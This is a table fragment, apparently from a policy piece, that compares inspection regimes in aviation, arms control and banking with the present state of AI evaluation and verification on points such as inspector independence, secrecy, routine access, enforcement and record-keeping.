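| The host doesn't choose or control the inspectors | The FAA relied on Boeing's employees; plant operators can't pick theirs | Usually not; developers choose most evaluators | No inspectorate exists |
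| Inspection protects secrets | Covers on warheads; fear for trade secrets helped sink the biological weapons agreement | Yes, through work on company premises, but at some cost to what inspectors see | Not yet; the technical methods need development |
| Inspections happen routinely | Chemical inspectors make routine visits, but nobody has used challenge inspections | Beginning at Anthropic and OpenAI | No |
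| Someone acts on the findings | The FAA grounded the 737 MAX; bank supervisors let warnings pile up | Mostly the developer's choice | No agreed penalties |
| Records let inspectors account for the past | South Africa's did and Iraq's did not | Uneven; some developers track their computing poorly | Unknown |
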